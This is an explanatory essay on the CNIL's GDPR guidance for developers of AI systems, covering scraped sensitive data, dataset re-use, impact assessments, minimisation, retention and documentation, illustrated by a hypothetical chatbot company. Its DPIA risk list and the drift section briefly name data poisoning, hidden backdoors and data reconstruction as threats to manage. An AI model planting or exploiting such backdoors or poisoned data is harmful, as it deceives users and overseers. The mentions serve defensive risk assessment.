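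The CNIL added a rule to sheet 4 for sensitive data not covered by the exceptions, after respondents said they could not guarantee that a scraped dataset contained none. Developers must first take measures to exclude irrelevant sensitive data automatically, by filtering or by avoiding sites that by nature gather such data. If small amounts still get through unintentionally, the processing is not unlawful. Once developers learn of this data, they must delete it immediately and automatically, as far as possible.

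The chatbot company should therefore leave out patient forums and filter its other sources. If the remark about the neighbour on a gardening forum gets past the filter, the company has not broken the law, but it must delete the remark when the neighbour complains. Any developer of a large language model knows that some sensitive data remain in its dataset. The CNIL does not say whether this general knowledge counts as learning of sensitive data and obliges the developer to keep searching.

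The CNIL takes the rule from *GC and Others* (C-136/17), a 2019 EU Court of Justice ruling about people who wanted Google to remove links to pages containing sensitive data about them. The Court held that the prohibition applies to a search engine operator "in the context of its responsibilities, powers and possibilities". In practice, the operator has to examine a link when the person concerned asks for its removal, but does not have to check every page in advance.

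Search engines and AI developers both automatically collect too many pages to check by hand, and neither published the original text. But several respondents objected that the Court had taken account of search engines' role in informing the public, which a training dataset does not share. The remedy also differs, because people can search for their own name, find a link and ask for its removal, but they can't search a private dataset. Deleting a sentence from the dataset also does not remove it from a model that has already memorised it.

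The *Meta* ruling, which the CNIL cites, poses a further difficulty. The Court said that the prohibition applies whether or not the controller intends to obtain sensitive information. It added that if a controller collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them when collecting them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition, unless an exception applies. Web scraping largely fits this description. The CNIL kept its interpretation, provided that the developer's tools considerably limit the risk of collecting sensitive data and do not target such data. It acknowledged that European authorities needed to agree on the point, on which respondents said they were divided.

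The analogy with search engines supports a duty that depends on what the controller can do. It gives weaker support to tolerating the sensitive data that remains after filtering, because AI developers choose their sources and can exclude more than a general search engine can. The CNIL's duty to filter in advance partly makes up for this difference, but a developer that relies on the CNIL's rule still takes a legal risk until the EU Court of Justice decides a case about AI training.

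In November 2025, the European Commission proposed settling the matter by amending the GDPR through its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would confirm that legitimate interest can support AI development, subject to the balancing test and an unconditional right to object. It would also add an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remain in a dataset or model despite measures to avoid them. The developer would have to remove any such data it found or, if removal took disproportionate effort, prevent the data from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. This resembles the CNIL's rule but would be easier to apply to a finished model. EU institutions were still negotiating the package in summer 2026, according to Captain Compliance's *EDPB Draft Guidelines on Anonymization and AI Web Scraping Spotlight Re-Identification Risks*.

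### Re-using the company's own data

Once the chatbot is on sale, the company will have records of users' conversations and may want to train on them. If it told users about this when it collected the data, it needs only a legal basis for the training. If it did not, and has neither their consent nor a law that authorises the re-use, it must carry out the *compatibility test* in Article 6(4) of the GDPR to determine whether the new purpose fits the original one.

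The CNIL lists five factors for this test: the link between the two purposes, the context of collection and what people could reasonably expect, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the data subjects, and the safeguards. It accepts that a text editor may re-use a person's corrections to AI-generated sentences to personalise their suggestions, if there are sufficient safeguards, such as a right to object without giving reasons. Training a general model on everyone's conversations has a weaker link to the original service. In its 2025 sheet, the CNIL gives the example of an online coaching platform that wants to train a chatbot on its clients' exchanges. The clients expect confidentiality, so the platform needs their consent.

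Re-use for scientific research or statistics is presumed compatible, as long as it complies with the GDPR and the controller does not use the data to make decisions about the data subjects. The CNIL considers that training a model usually does not qualify as a statistical purpose, even though machine learning relies on statistical techniques. A statistical purpose means producing aggregated, anonymous figures for their own sake, whereas a developer uses statistics to train a model. If training counted as a statistical purpose, almost any company could avoid the compatibility test.

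The presumption of compatibility for research does not cover the re-use of research data for commercial purposes. A laboratory that wants to turn its research data into a commercial product must anonymise them first or pass the compatibility test, and it loses the exceptions that the GDPR grants to research.

### Public datasets

Instead of scraping the web itself, the chatbot company could download a dataset that somebody else has published. The publisher answers for putting it online, but if the company re-uses a manifestly unlawful dataset, it could also commit the French criminal offence of *recel*, which covers knowingly handling the proceeds of a crime. The CNIL recommends four checks and illustrates each with a dataset that raises an alarm:

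| Check | Example of a problem |
|---|---|
| The description names the source | Video surveillance footage with no stated source |
| The dataset does not manifestly come from a crime, and no authority has ordered its deletion or banned its re-use | Data bought on the dark web after a computer intrusion |
| There is no clear doubt that the dataset is lawful | Precise journeys to work of thousands of identifiable people, with no details of the source |
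| It contains no sensitive data or data on criminal offences, or the re-user makes further checks | Health records of a hundred hospital patients, found on a forum |

Minor faults by the publisher, such as incomplete information to data subjects, do not automatically make re-use unlawful.

Some respondents found the check for court decisions too restrictive, and several asked how to prove that no obvious doubt existed. In 2024 the CNIL replied only that controllers must judge this case by case. Its January 2026 summary is more helpful, explaining that re-users do not have to verify that the publisher met every GDPR duty, and that the four checks are "generally sufficient" if re-users follow the CNIL's other recommendations. Re-users must investigate further if information they receive, especially from people in the dataset, points to a problem.

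This division of work is reasonable for a modest, well-described dataset. It helps the chatbot company less, because a large collection of web text will probably contain sensitive data and so need further checks under the fourth item. The company also can't avoid the scraping rules by letting others do the scraping, because the EDPB's draft guidelines cover organisations that re-use scraped datasets as well as those that scrape, as the law firm Sidley notes in *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026).

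### Bought data

A seller that collected data for another purpose must first check that selling the data is compatible with that purpose. The buyer must carry out at least the four checks above, and it has less excuse for ignorance than someone who downloads a public file, because it can question the seller. The CNIL recommends a contract, although the GDPR does not expressly require one. The contract should state the source and context of collection, the legal basis, what the seller told the data subjects, and any guarantees that the sharing is lawful.

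A buyer that wants to rely on consent obtained by the seller must be able to prove that people gave valid consent. A contract clause obliging the seller to obtain consent does not prove that people gave it. The CNIL had taken this position in a June 2023 decision against the advertising company Criteo. The contract can, however, require the seller to hand over the evidence and keep it for a set time.

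### Models trained on unlawfully processed data

Under the EDPB's December 2024 opinion, the effect of a developer's breach of these rules on the finished model depends mainly on whether the model is anonymous. If the model still contains personal data and the same company deploys it, authorities must assess case by case whether the original breach also makes the deployment unlawful. If another company deploys it, authorities should consider whether that company appropriately checked how the model was developed, including where the data came from and whether an authority or court had found a breach. If the developer has made the model anonymous, the original breach should not affect its later operation.

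An insurer should therefore ask about the web text before using the chatbot company's model. In the third situation, a developer that collected data unlawfully remains liable for the collection, even though it may keep the benefit of the training. Authorities can fine the developer or order it to erase all or part of the dataset and, where proportionate, the model, as Fox Rothschild (2024) notes in its summary of the opinion.

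## Impact assessments, data minimisation and keeping training data

In sheets 5, 6 and 7, the CNIL explains how much text the chatbot company may collect once it has a valid legal basis, how it must protect the people mentioned in that text, and when it must delete the text. Sheet 5 covers the *data protection impact assessment* (DPIA), a written analysis of the risks that processing creates for people and the measures the controller will take to address those risks. The GDPR requires a DPIA before any processing that is likely to create a high risk, and the controller must revise it as the project changes.

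### When a developer needs a DPIA

In sheet 5, *Carrying out an data protection impact assessment if necessary* (2024), the CNIL starts from nine criteria in the EDPB's guidelines. If a project meets at least two of them, the controller should presume that it needs a DPIA. Five are particularly relevant to AI development:

- collecting sensitive data or other highly personal data, such as location or financial data;
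- collecting personal data on a large scale;
- collecting data about vulnerable people, such as minors;
- combining datasets;
- innovative uses, or new technological or organisational solutions.

A project that meets only one criterion still needs a DPIA if it carries significant risks, such as a data breach or discrimination. A DPIA is presumed necessary when a project meets several criteria, but the controller can go without one if it can establish with sufficient certainty that the project does not expose people to high risks. The CNIL also lists types of processing that always require a DPIA, including some profiling and automated decision-making.

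Respondents to the 2023 consultation found two of the criteria, large scale and innovative use, hard to apply without exact thresholds. The CNIL refused to set any and offered examples instead, replying that controllers must judge their own processing in context.

Whether processing is large-scale depends more on the number of people than on the number of files. The CNIL describes a research organisation that collects millions of landscape photographs from around the world. If only a few thousand show recognisable people, the processing is not large-scale, though other criteria may still call for a DPIA. A provider that scrapes a considerable volume of personal data from the web to train a conversational agent's language model, however, can be processing on a large scale. These examples are too far apart to give much guidance to a developer with photographs of 200,000 recognisable people.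 The CNIL could have added an example between the two without setting a fixed number, which would ignore how intrusive the data are.

### Whether deep learning is still an innovative use

The CNIL judges innovation by the general state of technical knowledge, so a technique is not innovative merely because it is new to the company using it. The criterion excludes techniques that researchers have validated for several years and tested in real conditions. The CNIL gives the example of random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees, when the risks of using them are known. The criterion covers new techniques whose risks are still poorly understood, such as deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The CNIL's example is generative systems whose behaviour nobody can anticipate in all situations.

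Deep learning in general was already a doubtful example of innovative use in 2024, and it is out of date in 2026. Neural networks have recognised images and speech in everyday products for more than a decade, and many of them now meet the CNIL's own test for an established technique. A company that trains a standard network to read number plates could reasonably argue that its use is not innovative. Generative systems are still a better example. They are now common, but the test also depends on whether people understand the risks, which widespread use does not guarantee. The CNIL's January 2026 summary keeps innovative use as a criterion but does not mention deep learning under it.

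The chatbot company meets at least two criteria even if its technique counts as established, because it collects personal data on a large scale, combines text from many sources and will pick up some sensitive data.

### High-risk and general-purpose systems

The comments on the draft included a request to clarify whether a system that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as one that screens job applicants, automatically needs a DPIA when its development involves personal data. The CNIL and its staff have worded their answers differently. Two of the answers come from presentations of the sheets, one by Leautier and Artola and the other by Malroux (2024), in *CNIL's first recommendations for GDPR-compliant AI systems*.

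| Document | A DPIA for a high-risk system is |
|---|---|
| CNIL, reply to comments, February 2024 | "mandatory" |
| Leautier and Artola, April 2024 | "obligatoire" (mandatory) |
| CNIL, English version of sheet 5, June 2024 | "presumed necessary" |
| Malroux, June 2024 | "mandatory" |
| CNIL, summary, January 2026 | "in principle necessary" |

Presuming that a high-risk AI system needs a DPIA, rather than making one mandatory, lets a developer show that its system is an exception. The presumption fits the GDPR better, because the GDPR bases the need for a DPIA on risks to people from the use of their data, while the AI Act also classifies systems as high-risk for reasons of product safety. A safety component for a machine could be high-risk under the Act even if its developer used very little personal data. In practice, the difference is small, because a developer that skips the DPIA has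 to show that the risk is low, which is hard to do without writing much of the same analysis.

The January 2026 summary is also less strict about ordinary systems. In it, the CNIL calls a DPIA "strongly recommended" when a project meets two criteria, but in sheet 5 it presumes that one is required. A developer that reads only the summary could think the DPIA is optional. The developer should follow the sheet, because the duty comes from Article 35 of the GDPR and a summary cannot relax it.

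An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The CNIL had suggested that developers base the DPIA on the technical documentation the Act requires, and it was exploring a single document for both. Because the delay does not affect the GDPR's requirement of a DPIA, many developers will now need the DPIA before that documentation.

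The CNIL says that developing general-purpose systems, or the large "foundation" models beneath them, "requires" a DPIA in most cases when it involves personal data, even though the AI Act does not treat these systems as high-risk by default. Its reasons are that nobody can list all their uses, and that distributing them could harm both the people whose data is in the training set and the people on whom the systems are later used. The chatbot company should therefore plan on a DPIA however it applies the criteria.

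### What the assessment covers

The scope of the DPIA depends on what the developer knows about later use. If the developer knows the use and will also be the controller in deployment, the CNIL recommends one DPIA for both phases. If someone else will deploy the system for a known use, the developer can offer a DPIA template, but the deployer remains responsible for its own DPIA. The developer of a general-purpose system can assess only the development phase. This applies to the chatbot company for its customers' uses, though it could also assess the chatbot it runs on its own website.

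The CNIL lists risks specific to AI that a DPIA should take into account:

- misuse of the training data, particularly after a breach;
- discrimination introduced during development, for example because the system performs worse for some groups;
- false content about real people, which can damage their reputation;
- decisions that become automatic in practice, because staff cannot check the system's output or fear trouble if they overrule it;
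- attacks specific to AI, such as poisoning the training data, planting a hidden backdoor or reconstructing data from a model;
- extraction of confidential data from the system;
- people's loss of control over what they have published online;
- serious systemic and ethical risks, such as effects on democracy or fundamental rights.

A developer that uses several sources must assess each source and the combined dataset. The chatbot company, for example, may be able to identify someone only when it holds both a name from one site and an anonymous confession from another. The loss of control also deserves particular attention because it affects everyone whose posts the company collects, even if the model never repeats them.

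The DPIA must lead to an action plan. The CNIL suggests technical measures such as synthetic data, simulated attacks and *differential privacy*, which adds noise so that the result reveals little about any one person. It also suggests organisational measures, such as restricting and logging access to the dataset. It recommends publishing all or part of the DPIA, leaving out trade secrets and details that would weaken security.

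### Assessing somebody else's model

Some respondents said that a company fine-tuning a third party's model would struggle to carry out a DPIA, because it knows little about how that model was made. The CNIL replied that its advice to model designers was enough. Designers should pass their DPIA on to re-users and, for open-source models, publish one complete enough for others to assess the risks.

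This reply depends on suppliers sharing their DPIAs, which the CNIL only recommends. If the chatbot company keeps its DPIA secret, the insurer that wants to fine-tune the company's model must still cover the model in its own risk analysis. The insurer can ask questions, run tests or choose another supplier, but the CNIL's advice gives it no way to find out which forums the company scraped. The reply works best for suppliers that want business customers in the EU, because they have a commercial reason to share the document.

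### Four design questions

Developers can avoid some of the risks a DPIA identifies by designing a system that needs less personal data. In sheet 6, *Taking into account data protection when designing the system* (2024), the CNIL asks developers to consider the system's objective, the method, the data they select and whether the resulting choices are sound.

The objective includes the expected output, the acceptable level of performance and the uses the developer excludes. The CNIL gives the example of a system that estimates from camera images how many people are standing in a tram. One option is to detect people with a neural network and subtract the number of seats. If the tram has 60 seats and the network detects 85 people, the system estimates that 25 are standing. The other option is a network that analyses each person's posture. The first option will be wrong when passengers stand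 beside empty seats, but it may be accurate enough if the operator only needs occupancy statistics. It also needs less training data and costs less to build, so the CNIL prefers it.

If two methods achieve the same result, the developer must choose the one that uses less personal data. For example, to sound an alarm when somebody enters a dangerous part of a warehouse, the CNIL prefers an infrared motion detector to a camera with image analysis, because the detector does not record anyone's image. A developer must also prefer a method without machine learning if it serves the purpose, and must justify any use of deep learning. The January 2026 summary is slightly stricter about performance. In it, the CNIL asks for the technique that uses the least personal data to reach the desired result or one "of the same order", so a small gain in accuracy may not justify a much larger dataset.

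The chatbot company can easily justify using deep learning, because no simpler technique produces comparable conversation. Explaining why it is training a new model will be harder. The CNIL suggests comparing a developer's own model with an existing pre-trained one, and Leautier and Artola ask whether a pre-trained model would be enough. Fine-tuning an existing model could spare the company most of its scraping, but the company would then depend on data that another had collected.

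Data selection has four dimensions: volume, categories, type (for example real, synthetic or pseudonymised) and sources. Developers should choose the least intrusive format that works, such as an age range instead of a date of birth. In its checklist *Développement des systèmes d'IA* (July 2025), the CNIL asks developers to justify how many people the data cover, how far back they go and how detailed they are.

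The CNIL accepts several justifications for the amount of data used, including tests with different amounts, the need for a representative dataset and practices the scientific community commonly accepts. Testing may show the tram operator that its system stops improving after a certain number of images. It limits the developer of a language model much less, since more varied text usually improves the model at least a little. Common practice is also a weak limit, because if every leading developer trains on as much of the web as it can collect, each can cite the others to justify doing the same.

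### The objection that developers must test first

Several contributors thought data minimisation was hard to reconcile with AI development. They pointed out that developers often cannot tell which architecture is best until they have tested it on data, for example in a pilot. A rule that makes developers choose the method needing the least data before they collect any seems to require knowledge they can get only through such testing.

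The CNIL replied that minimisation sets no explicit threshold and does not prohibit large datasets, but requires developers to anticipate their needs as well as they can before collecting data. The CNIL also tightened the text in response, reserving deep learning for cases where no alternative uses less data and requiring a real need for data that is especially identifying, such as photographs and videos. Sheet 6 allows for uncertainty about how an architecture will perform, because the CNIL assesses compliance in light of available scientific knowledge. A developer that made a reasonable choice on the evidence at the time should therefore not be in breach merely because a method that uses less data later proves just as good.

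A developer can answer much of the objection with a pilot study, which tests its choices on a small scale using fictitious, synthetic or anonymised data, or personal data it has collected lawfully. In one of the CNIL's examples, volunteers for a film recommendation system report what they watched during one week and over the following days, and the developer anonymises their identifiers. In another, a researcher collects social media data only from the pages of people who have consented. This sample may not represent the whole network, but it can be adequate for studying hateful content or targeted advertising, and the people concerned know about the project.

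Pilots are less conclusive for large language models, because some abilities and faults appear only at scale. Before collecting the full dataset, the chatbot company could still use a pilot to compare filters, measure how often each type of site contains personal data and drop sources that add little.

### Ethics committees

The CNIL recommends consulting an ethics committee as a good practice. Its members should come from different disciplines and have nothing to gain from its opinions. The committee can ask, for example, whether misuse of the system could cause serious harm, or whether people have enough information to exercise their rights. Its opinions may be binding or advisory. If they are advisory, the CNIL suggests measures to prevent managers from ignoring them, such as requiring consultation in defined cases and written replies from the project's owner.

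Respondents asked what the committee was for. The CNIL answered that the committee gives an internal opinion on a project and does not replace the organisation's governance or the competent authorities. A small organisation can appoint a single adviser instead. In a start-up, that adviser will probably be an employee whose salary depends on the product, which makes the recommended independence hard to achieve.

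### Cleaning and reducing the dataset

Sheet 7, *Taking data protection into account in data collection and management* (2024), covers the stage after the developer has chosen its sources. Apart from the limits on scraping, it concerns work that engineers largely do anyway, such as correcting errors, looking for outliers and removing duplicates and unnecessary fields. For the chatbot company, removing duplicates also protects privacy, because a model is more likely to memorise a passage that appears many times in its training data.

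The developer must then identify irrelevant data and delete them. The CNIL mentions statistical methods for finding features that largely repeat one another, and *pruning*, which removes examples that contribute little to training. Research suggests that pruning can reduce computing time without significantly harming the model. Sometimes the developer can keep only the features extracted from the data. In a study of how hate speech spreads, for instance, a researcher could classify the comments under a post and then delete their text.

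For the remaining data, the CNIL describes two kinds of protection. *Generalisation* makes a detail less precise, and *randomisation* adds noise to weaken the link between the data and a person. For example, the developer of a diagnostic system might keep only the month and year of a patient's birth, which the CNIL says drastically reduces the risk of a privacy leak without harming the system's ability to generalise to new data.

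These measures can make it harder for people to exercise their rights. If a developer keeps only the statistical district where an image was recorded, instead of the address, it may no longer be able to find a person's images when that person asks for access. Stripping usernames and page addresses from the chatbot company's text protects forum members if the dataset leaks, but makes a member's posts harder to find and delete. The company could keep the page addresses in a separate, better-protected file, since the CNIL accepts that developers may need metadata to answer such requests and asks them to secure it.

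Security measures include encrypting backups, logging access and tracking copies. An unprotected copy on an engineer's laptop can expose the data even if the main dataset is well protected. In its January 2026 summary, the CNIL notes that training data may be easier to reach through an ordinary software flaw than by attacking the model.

### Monitoring drift

A dataset that is relevant and accurate at first may not stay that way. *Data drift* is a growing difference between the training data and the data a system processes in use. It can occur when a replacement sensor measures slightly differently, or when a system no longer detects faces because people have started wearing masks, as they did during the Covid-19 pandemic. Malicious users can also poison a system that keeps learning. The CNIL gives two other reasons to review a dataset. Facts about a person may change, for example when they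 move house, and a new technique may achieve the same performance with less data.

The CNIL recommends that developers regularly compare their data with the original sources, a step they can automate. It also recommends review by trained staff or an ethics committee, and keeping up with new research. By rechecking the forums it scraped, the chatbot company could find posts that members had deleted and remove its own copies. Rechecking the whole web would be expensive. The CNIL asks for more frequent checks where data is more likely to change, so the company could start with sites where people often edit or delete personal posts.

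### How long to keep training data

Developers must set a retention period for the development phase in advance and justify it, for instance by citing their experience with earlier projects. The CNIL expects training and testing to last from a few weeks to several months, except where a system learns continuously. The retention period applies to every copy of the data, including samples engineers extracted, and developers must tell data subjects how long it is.

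The developer should in principle delete the data when the development team no longer needs them for its daily work, but it may keep some for maintenance or to improve the product. Leautier and Artola recommend selecting the data afresh at this point rather than archiving the whole dataset. The developer must store the retained data separately and restrict access to them. Maintenance can last several years if the risk to people is low. Improving the product is a further purpose, so the developer needs a legal basis for it and must disclose it. The CNIL's checklist also includes a plan to delete the data automatically once the improvement is complete.

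The CNIL does not let companies renew the retention period indefinitely by starting one development cycle after another. This affects those that release a new model every few months and want to train each one on the same text. The chatbot company would have to explain for every new model why it still needs the old posts. The CNIL is more lenient about costly datasets that become research standards, and repeats this position in a later announcement, *AI and GDPR*, but that is of little help with a commercial dataset that nobody outside the company can use.

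Respondents warned that short retention periods could prevent audits, particularly those that measure bias. If a recruitment system rejects too many women, an auditor may need the training data to find out why. The draft already allowed retention for audits planned during maintenance, and the CNIL responded to the warning by stating more clearly that a developer may sort training data and keep them for audits, provided that it restricts access, encrypts the data and pseudonymises or anonymises them as soon as possible. The final sheet allows this only where documentation or general statistics about the dataset would not give a similar result.

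The CNIL refused to extend this to legal disputes. A developer cannot keep data merely in case a dispute arises that requires them. Almost any company can imagine being sued, so the opposite rule would have allowed permanent storage. However, the refusal may leave both sides without evidence, including a person who later claims that the company used their posts unlawfully.

Deleting training data also affects what people can ask a developer to do about a model. The default duty to retrain a model after a valid erasure request applies only while the developer still holds the training data. Without that data, it is also harder to tell whether the model could have memorised something about the person. If the chatbot company deletes its text promptly, it limits the damage from a breach but will probably have to rely on output filters. The CNIL has not explained how developers should weigh these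 effects. Keeping a selected, well-protected subset for a fixed maintenance period would be a defensible compromise if the company can justify its selection.

### Documenting the dataset

The CNIL provides a template for describing a dataset, based on models such as *Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2021 proposal by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues. It recommends that developers document every dataset they create or make available, and any existing dataset they change substantially. The description should help to show that the data was collected lawfully, to trace the data until deletion and to prevent unplanned uses. The CNIL also recommends giving the description to those who use the dataset or a model trained on it.

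Much of the description can go into the DPIA. It would also give the chatbot company a lasting record of which sites it scraped, when, and with which filters, after the text is gone. The insurer could use that record for its own assessment, and the company could use it to answer a complaint. The company should write the description during collection, because nobody can reliably reconstruct those details from the finished model.
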